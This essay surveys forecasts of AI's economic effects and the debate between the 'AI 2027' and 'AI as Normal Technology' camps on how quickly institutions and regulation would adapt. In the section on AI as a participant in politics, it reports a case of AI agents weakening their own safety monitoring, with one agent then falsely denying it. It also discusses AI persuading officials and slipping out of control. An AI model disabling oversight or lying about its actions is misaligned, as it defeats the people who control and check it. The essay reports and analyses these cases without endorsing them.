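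Epoch AI's GATE model of AI automation does not include regulation. The researchers list rules against automating occupations such as lawyers and judges among the bottlenecks they may add later. To avoid arbitrary assumptions about markets, they have a single benevolent planner make all the investment decisions, but this also leaves out politics, including permit delays and elections. A user could imitate strict rules by making full automation harder to reach, though this would treat a legal barrier as a technical one. The researchers say there is still very little evidence for setting many of the model's most important numbers, including ρ, which determines how easily some tasks can substitute for others.

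*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace workers and copy themselves. In 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, Agent World's economy grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster and was about 3.6 times larger by the end. The simulations assume that AI is safe and that there are no major policy constraints or transition costs.

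Sytsma defines Tool World as a future in which AI is never able, or never allowed, to replace people fully. In the second case, Tool World has a strict and permanent law requiring human control, and the difference in growth between the two futures is the growth lost to that law. Partly relaxing the law would recover little of that growth. Where AI systems made up less than a quarter of researchers, growth was only marginally faster than in Tool World. Where they made up at least 90%, growth was more than 25 percentage points a year faster by 2045.

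Sytsma also estimates the cost of delaying the moment when AI systems can copy themselves. In the median simulation, a one-year delay costs about 60% of a year's GDP, or roughly $1.4 trillion per month. If an American regulation were causing the delay, the 225 days of compulsory waiting that a major repeal can involve would cost about $10 trillion. A year's delay costs 20% of GDP or less in the lowest 5% of simulations, and 380% or more in the highest 5%.

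Sytsma infers that safety measures causing a delay of two years or more would cost too much to be worthwhile, because a very cautious planner would give up Agent World altogether for safety benefits worth 1.2 times GDP. The comparison is shaky because the two sums measure different things. The cost of delay comes from the median simulation, while the cautious planner gives most weight to simulations in which AI achieves little. This mismatch is the only reason a two-year delay appears to cost as much as a ban lasting until 2045. The report is more useful for estimating how strong the pressure on a restrictive law might become. It does not show how governments would respond, and Sytsma lists regulation and public opinion among the forces outside the model.

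Some economists treat rules as inputs that the modeller adjusts. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) matches parts of a growth model to policies that might change them. For instance, occupational regulation affects labour efficiency, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under relaxed rules, affect how fast knowledge builds up. A 10% change in capital per worker, which such policies could influence, moves wages and labour's share of income by about 4%. The model can help estimate a policy's effects, but it doesn't represent what makes a government more likely to adopt it.

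### What surveys of economists include

Survey forecasts include the effects of regulation, but nobody can separate those effects from the rest of the answer. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 only in terms of what the systems could do, then told respondents to bear in mind that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into organisations might delay its use.

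In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist still expected growth of 3.5% a year around 2050, compared with 2.5% without assuming any scenario. AI experts expected 5.3%. Both forecasts for the rapid scenario are far below 30%.

On the economists' median forecasts, American output in 2050 would be about 40% larger in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Under the formula for forbidden tasks, with ρ = −1, AI would raise output that much by taking over only about 15% of tasks. The forecasts are therefore cautious, as if about 85% of the economy's tasks would still be closed to AI twenty years after it could do most of them. The economists may also expect large numbers of people to stop working, which would hold output down, but that could explain only part of why the forecasts are so low.

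Their written explanations do not show how much of it they blame on law. Their most common reason was that earlier technologies such as electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. One economist wrote that "regulatory hurdles will slow progress down" and also cited the time it takes to build power plants and robots. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, reports that some of the people who expected the fastest growth thought AI would bring breakthroughs in governance as well as science, so they were in effect assuming responsive institutions.

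Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI would improve. Regulation is one of several things that could explain this disagreement. A follow-up survey could test this by describing each scenario's laws as well as its technology. One group might forecast growth assuming that today's licensing and approval rules last until 2050, and another assuming that governments remove most of them by 2035.

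### Rules that give way under pressure

The formula for forbidden tasks gives a reason to doubt that rules would stay fixed. With ρ = −1, halving the share of tasks closed to AI always quadruples output. If 10% of tasks are closed, output rises 100-fold, and if 5% are closed, it rises 400-fold. A government that kept 10% closed by law when it could open half of them would forgo three quarters of what its economy could produce. Each rule holds back more output as other bottlenecks disappear, so the assumption that it will not change is least plausible when it has the largest effect on the forecast.

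In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman argued, without a formal model, that institutions would respond to the economic gains from AI. He said building restrictions in cities such as New York and San Francisco have pushed home prices to several times construction costs, but other places allow rapid construction, particularly when the rewards are large. If the United States refused to allow AI-run industry and the United Arab Emirates could multiply its income 100-fold by permitting it, he thinks the Emirates would go ahead and its success would push stricter countries to change. In the meantime, cheap AI lawyers would help companies through the paperwork.

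A simple model shows how much depends on the strength of this effect. It is an illustration with invented numbers and not a forecast. Let v be the value that a rule blocks each year, as a percentage of today's national income, and let the chance that the government reforms the rule in any one year be:

yearly chance of reform = 2% × v^θ

θ (theta) measures how strongly governments respond to what a rule costs. If θ is 0, they do not respond, and every rule lasts 50 years on average. If θ is 1, a rule that costs twice as much is twice as likely to be reformed in a given year. The table gives the average wait for reform in two cases. In the first, AI has raised the blocked value to 25% of national income, where it stays. In the second, the blocked value starts at 1% and doubles every year, and the yearly chance of reform stops rising when it reaches 100%.

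| θ | Yearly chance of reform when v = 25 | Average wait if v stays at 25 | Average wait if v doubles yearly from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 50 years | 50 years |
| 0.25 | 4.5% | 22 years | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10 years | 8 years |
| 1 | 50% | 2 years | 5 years |

Raising θ alone cuts the average wait from 50 years to two. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology that institutions will absorb over decades is in effect choosing a θ close to 0, while Shulman's θ would be closer to 1. The last column gives some support to people who expect fast change, because even a weak response brings reform within about 12 years if the blocked value keeps doubling. The invented 2% also matters less there, since halving it would double every wait in the third column but add only about a year to the final figure in the table.

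Shulman's argument can work even if no government responds to pressure, because only one has to reform. If 50 countries each had an independent 2% chance of reform every year, the chance that at least one reformed in the first year would be 64%. Countries copy one another, so their chances are not independent, and a small country that reformed first would still need chips, machines and energy from stricter countries. How fast reform then spread to those countries would again depend on θ.

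The model allows only for relaxing rules and leaves out the pressures to keep or tighten them. As the market a rule protects grows, established firms and licensed professions may earn more from the rule, which gives them more reason to defend it. Accidents lead governments to tighten rules, as they did for American medicines in 1938 and 1962. Governments also respond to losses that people notice, and few people notice the loss when a rule prevents a factory from being built.

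A government might also use its gains to resist pressure. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) cites a model by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors in which those in power choose between regulating automation, sharing its proceeds and repressing the people who lose from it. Automation and repression reinforce each other in this model. The rules respond to economic pressure here too, but relaxing them may leave most people worse off.

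### Measuring how governments respond

Among their open questions, Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether delays caused by regulation follow a power law in the value of the technology, meaning that each doubling of the value shortens the delay by the same proportion. The delays in their illustrative model follow such a law, with θ as the exponent. They also ask whether governments have often blocked, for many decades, innovations worth a tenfold increase in GDP. They suggest that a quantitative review of economic history could help answer these questions.

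Such a review would need a long list of rules, with estimates of how much value each one blocked per year, when it began to do so, and when, if ever, the government relaxed it. The list would have to include rules still in force, because a list of only repealed rules would make governments look more responsive than they are. For example, it would include the building limits in New York and San Francisco, which block a great deal of value and have lasted for decades. Their persistence suggests that θ is low where the people who benefit from a rule also elect the officials who control it.

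Nobody records the value of what a rule prevented, so researchers would have to estimate it by comparing places with the rule to similar places without it. But places choose their own rules, and one that drops a rule early may differ from its neighbours in other ways that help its economy. Governments also tend not to pass rules that would be extremely expensive from the start, which leaves few costly rules to study.

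The largest gap would remain even with perfect records. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that few technologies, if any, have ever raised output tenfold. Almost every rule that researchers could measure blocked at most a few per cent of national income. To apply a θ estimated from those rules to advanced AI, researchers would have to assume that governments respond in the same way when the loss is a hundred times larger.

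## Why forecasters disagree about how fast institutions change

Nobody can measure how governments would respond to losses on that scale, so forecasters argue from the past cases they think are closest to AI. Those who start from electricity expect institutions to adapt over decades, while those who start from wartime industry expect them to change within a few years. The best-known version of this argument began in April 2025 with two opposing accounts published two weeks apart, *AI 2027* and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

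### The case for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, like electricity and the internet, and expect it to have large effects, but over decades. They divide the path from research to social effects into four stages: invention, which produces new methods such as language models; innovation, which turns those methods into products; adoption, when a person or firm decides to use a product; and diffusion, when organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of it. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a laboratory breakthrough may not speed up diffusion.

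Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on high-stakes decisions comes from about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, for example whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these tools rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They attribute this largely to safety, because developers struggle to test a complex model for every situation in which it will be used. A tool for detecting sepsis, from the health software company Epic, did well in internal tests and then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly detecting the doctor's own diagnosis.

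Electricity had little visible effect on productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factories had to reorganise to benefit from it. Owners who simply switched to electric power gained little. The gains came once they had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people, which took a lot of trial and error. By this comparison, an agency that gives its lawyers an AI drafting tool but keeps the same reviews and signatures would gain little.

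Learning from experience is also slow where mistakes are harmful. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars couldn't learn by crashing millions of times. Their developers had to improve them a little, test them on slightly harder roads, collect the data and repeat, which took over two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits in economic policy, where testing an idea means experimenting on people. They think societies probably won't allow many more such experiments for the sake of AI development, and shouldn't.

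*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to it, so an AI system can't remove them by improving its own design. Such limits can be hard to remove. American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks have become obvious.

They want to keep some of these limits. They would make AI safe mainly through controls around it, such as audits, automatic shut-offs and access to only the data needed for a task, and would rely much less on the model having good aims. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person tends to become a rubber stamp. They don't defend every delay either. They cite the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who accuses American agencies of a "procedure fetish", and warn that agencies that move too slowly may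 leave basic public functions to less accountable companies. Law can also speed up adoption. They think a 2000 statute that made electronic signatures valid was instrumental in the growth of online commerce.

Their view is therefore partly a recommendation, as they say, and this makes it harder to test. If a government abandoned its procedures next year, they could reply that it had chosen badly, which their account doesn't rule out.

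### The case for fast change

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman argues that good management is very valuable, as managers' high pay shows. He therefore expects companies to hand it to AI as soon as AI does it better, and he expects those that don't to lose business. If the law requires a human decision, he expects people to sign what their AI advisers prepare, as politicians and chief executives already sign memos from their staff. If such a law still held back production, he thinks the same commercial pressure would push governments to relax it.

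Wiblin added that slow adoption today might be weak evidence about later adoption. At present, managers have to work out how to fit AI into their organisations, and they learn slowly. Once AI manages better than they do, they can give it that job too. The decades that factory owners spent experimenting with electricity may be a poor guide, because a sufficiently capable AI, unlike an electric motor, could redesign the factory around itself.

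Shulman thinks economists resist this conclusion because of habits that usually serve them well. They extrapolate from recent decades of steady growth, although growth has sped up enormously over thousands of years. They also judge computers by their modest past effects, although until recently all the world's computers did far less computing than its human brains. By his rough estimate, one Nvidia H100 chip does as much computing as a brain, so adding 10 million of them to a world of 8 billion people increases the total by about an eighth of one per cent. Economists have also spent generations explaining that machines which take some jobs free people to do others, and this habit leads them to dismiss the idea of a machine that could do every job.

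If economists are wrong, this may explain why, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A sceptic could equally say that AI researchers underestimate regulation because they work in a lightly regulated industry.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the boldest users set the pace of AI adoption. A hospital needed meetings, contracts and training sessions before it could use a sepsis tool, whereas doctors started using ChatGPT without asking anyone. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The project's *AI 2027* scenario needs only three groups to adopt AI quickly: AI companies, the military, and politicians and their staff. AI companies can use new models in their own research without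 a regulator's permission. If that research produced superintelligence, the companies could use it to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape.

Narayanan and Kapoor read the evidence on doctors differently. Their guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The two surveys used different questions, and neither recorded how often the AI changed a treatment.

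Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) uses wartime industry, rather than electricity, as its historical comparison. During the Second World War the United States converted most of its civilian industry within a few years. Three years after the government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run in Michigan, the plant was producing a bomber an hour. Ford had nearly unlimited money and government support. Alexander expects a superintelligence to get both, because he thinks no government would settle for growth of 25% a year if full automation might give a rival 50%. But he doubts that superintelligence could do in one year what took officials three in the 1940s, as happens in the AI 2027 scenario he helped to write.

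### Slow rules and sudden danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless people solve very hard technical problems first, combines parts of both cases. In a written debate in 2021, the researcher Paul Christiano told him he expected world output to double over four years before it ever doubled in one, which would give people warning. Yudkowsky thought the warning might never come. Regulation keeps new technology out of much of the economy, including housing and medicine, so output might hardly change before someone built an AI too capable to control, which could be dangerous without any regulator's approval.

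If he is right, people could correctly predict that every agency will change slowly and still be wrong to feel reassured. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that AI does harm when people deploy it, and that institutions have the most control over deployment. The disagreement is then about whether an AI inside a company's data centre could gain power before anyone chose to give it any, which doesn't depend on how cautious a drug regulator is.

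### Which past cases count

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) largely accepts that institutions absorb AI slowly, but attributes this to the institutions themselves. It compares AI with smartphones, search engines and social media, which spread in years, and points out that earlier inventions gave people better tools while AI imitates thinking itself. It also cites the history of chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued that a person working with a computer would beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013, adding a human no longer helped. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but think chess is unusual because computing speed matters so much in it.

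The *AI 2027* team's favourite warning against dismissing extreme outcomes is from March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated its growth, and others relied on how rarely such extreme outcomes happen. The second group was wrong. The team admits that it could have picked a scare that came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, so the example shows only that a rare event can happen.

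Few of these cases involve a government rewriting its own procedures. Smartphones required little government action, and owners could rearrange their factories around electric motors without winning a vote. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's recent changes are a closer comparison. They began with a statute and a presidential order, but the agency has still missed its deadline for rewriting the rules.

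### A tool or a participant in politics

Narayanan and Kapoor think the useful measure is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people have always gained power through their tools. They expect that AI alone will seldom do much better than people using AI. Its political effects would then come from its users, whom laws could restrain as they do now. Their opponents expect AI to take part in politics itself and to be able to draft a bill, work out which senators might support it and run the agency the bill creates. External limits on AI would then be less secure, because it could influence the people who maintain them.

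Alexander argues that persuasion is an ordinary skill that some people learn better than others, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the most charming person alive had reached the limit of that skill. AI systems have already changed opinions more than champion debaters did, though most of the effect faded within months. This supports his argument about skill, but it is little evidence of whether AI could hold a coalition together for the years it can take to pass a statute.

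Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise forecasts that assume AI can dissolve any human institution. The criticism is fair for any scenario that doesn't explain which officials give way, or why. *AI 2027* does describe the lobbying, but its superintelligence faces almost no competent opponents.

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely denied it. These cases bear on whether controls outside the model will hold, and monitoring is the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. But OpenAI found out what had happened, and changing a software setting is very different from changing a law.

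### Whether a crisis could replace decades of adaptation

Alexander's forecast depends on rivalry with China creating an emergency like a world war. Emergencies let governments act quickly, but the effect may not last. The War Production Board, which directed the conversion of American industry to war production from 1942, closed within months of victory in 1945. Fast vaccine approval during the Covid-19 pandemic didn't speed up the review of ordinary medicines.

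A crisis can also produce new restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, probably in part because of automated trading. Regulators responded with rules that pause trading when prices move too sharply. An accident involving AI might lead governments to ban the systems that Alexander expects them to rush into use.

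Emergencies speed up institutional change most when the main obstacle is permission. Ford had been mass-producing cars for decades before the government asked it for bombers, so the government was paying for more of a skill the company already had. Most agencies, by contrast, have few people who understand AI. A president could order them to adopt it within a month, but the result would be the rushed deployment that Vaintrob fears.

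### Whether a detailed scenario is evidence

When the *AI 2027* team asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". They decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They consider forecasts of AI risk personal judgements, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. The AI Futures Project replies that skilled forecasters also disagree about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war, in one case by a factor of ten, but nobody concludes that governments should ignore nuclear war.

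An unlikely scenario can still be useful, because it can make its writer commit to an order of events, which lets readers find the step they doubt. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. One of the *AI 2027* writers commented under *My AI predictions for 2027* that the scenario was roughly his 80th percentile for speed, so he thought there was about an 80% chance that progress would be slower.

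In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like". Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, calls his predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo told her that he had tried to make his best guess for each year without being confident in every detail. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that he was remarkably accurate about the technology, but they say that he mostly got the direction of its social effects wrong and that he conceded this in a discussion with one of them. This is one essay by one person, but it suggests that a scenario's predictions about government deserve less weight than its predictions about AI technology.

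### Driverless cars

Narayanan and Kapoor also use driverless cars to argue that regulation and success are compatible. Waymo has been cautious and leads the industry. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its driverless unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces Waymo's technology back 20 years. The *AI 2027* team answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the 20 years may reflect how much data AI needed, and future AI might need much less.

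Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so those miles equal about 43 minutes of the country's driving.

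On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

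California's partial ban on Waymo supports the view that institutions change slowly, because a company with a far better injury record than human drivers lost permission over incidents that injured nobody. Officials reacted to a strange and visible failure, as people who fear blame tend to do. But the rules had let the service grow to half a million rides a week, and California left it running on city streets. A car that tries to drive around the police also has a real fault, so the main limit may be the technology. If California lifts the ban soon after Waymo fixes the fault, the technology was the obstacle, but if the ban lasts for years after a proven fix, the institution is.

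### Use at work

Business data for late 2026 mostly look like gradual diffusion. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) show that a quarter of American businesses use AI and that the share is rising slowly, though it is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%.

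Software is the clearest example of how each step in a process has its own speed limit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). AI made writing code much faster, but the other steps needed to get software to users held back most of the gain.

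AI companies look very different from the national averages. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. *AI 2027* predicts gains like this for the boldest adopters, and the national averages match what Narayanan and Kapoor expect of everyone else, so average adoption can't settle which forecast is right. It matters more whether progress inside a few companies eventually changes the rest of the economy, and those companies' code output can't show that.

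### What both sides agree on

The two groups looked for firm disagreements about the near future at a workshop in July 2025 and found none. That November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Nicholas Carlini organised and first drafted. Both groups expect AI to behave as a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, including learning and adapting, only faster and more cheaply. If someone builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, both agree that the result would not be normal, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would have failed.

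Forecasters disagree about how strong AGI could come about. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have to learn from long use in the real world, which would slow its arrival. *AI 2027* describes how AI companies could reach it by automating their own research. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who worked on that scenario, gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively.

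Both groups say that governments need their own experts, that independent auditors should test frontier models, and that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. They also agree that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including government decision-making. *AI 2027* leaves open the possibility of handing such decisions to AI later, once researchers have rigorously shown that the systems are safe. The high-impact systems that American agencies already run are not necessarily autonomous, but it is hard to say how much the human reviewers add.

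The two groups expected similar things until about 2029, so an uneventful 2027 would not have been evidence for either. That changed in 2026, when the *AI 2027* team brought its dates forward again. The next year or so should therefore test the team's forecasts of the technology, though not how quickly agencies would use it.

### The predictions so far

| Prediction | Who made it | Position in December 2026 |
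|---|---|---|
| AI will not meaningfully beat trained people, especially teams, at forecasting world events | Narayanan and Kapoor | In doubt: AI has probably matched individual experts, but recent tests against good teams are lacking |
| AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | Narayanan and Kapoor | Untested: AI beats expert persuaders at changing opinions, but the experiments asked for little sacrifice |
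| 2027 will look much like 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor | Too early to judge |
| In early 2029, AI will still not be able to discover new science independently | Both groups | Wrong for mathematics, two years early |
| AI may match or beat experts on existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Both groups | On course |
| The US Department of Defense will contract directly with a leading AI company in late 2026 | *AI 2027* | Happened in July 2025 |
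| AI will greatly speed up AI research by the end of 2025 | *AI 2027* | Fell well short, though the pace rose in 2026 |

The forecasters shared the error about science. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), on LessWrong, found that people and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. People still choose many of the problems, so someone could defend the prediction by stressing the word "independently", but that would be a generous reading. Mathematical results need no laboratory, volunteers or permit, so this failure does little to weaken the claim that the outside world sets the pace elsewhere.

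*AI 2027* predicted that the US Department of Defense would sign contracts with AI companies more than a year later than it did. In July 2025, the department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. But a contract is only the beginning of adoption, and in the scenario's account of late 2026, purchasing rules slow the work after the department has decided to buy.

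The forecast of research speed matters most to the team's argument because everything later in the story depends on it. A commenter on Second Thoughts noted that, by the team's own estimate in early 2026, AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% of the amount they had predicted. METR later estimated that most of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI's help, which suggests a larger effect.

That estimate matters to the other side too. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI comes to improve itself without people. Anthropic says it has not reached that point. According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked straight out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That period ends this month. AI agents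 now complete software tasks that take skilled people a day or more, but the groups never agreed on what an assistant would have to do, or how reliably, to meet that condition.
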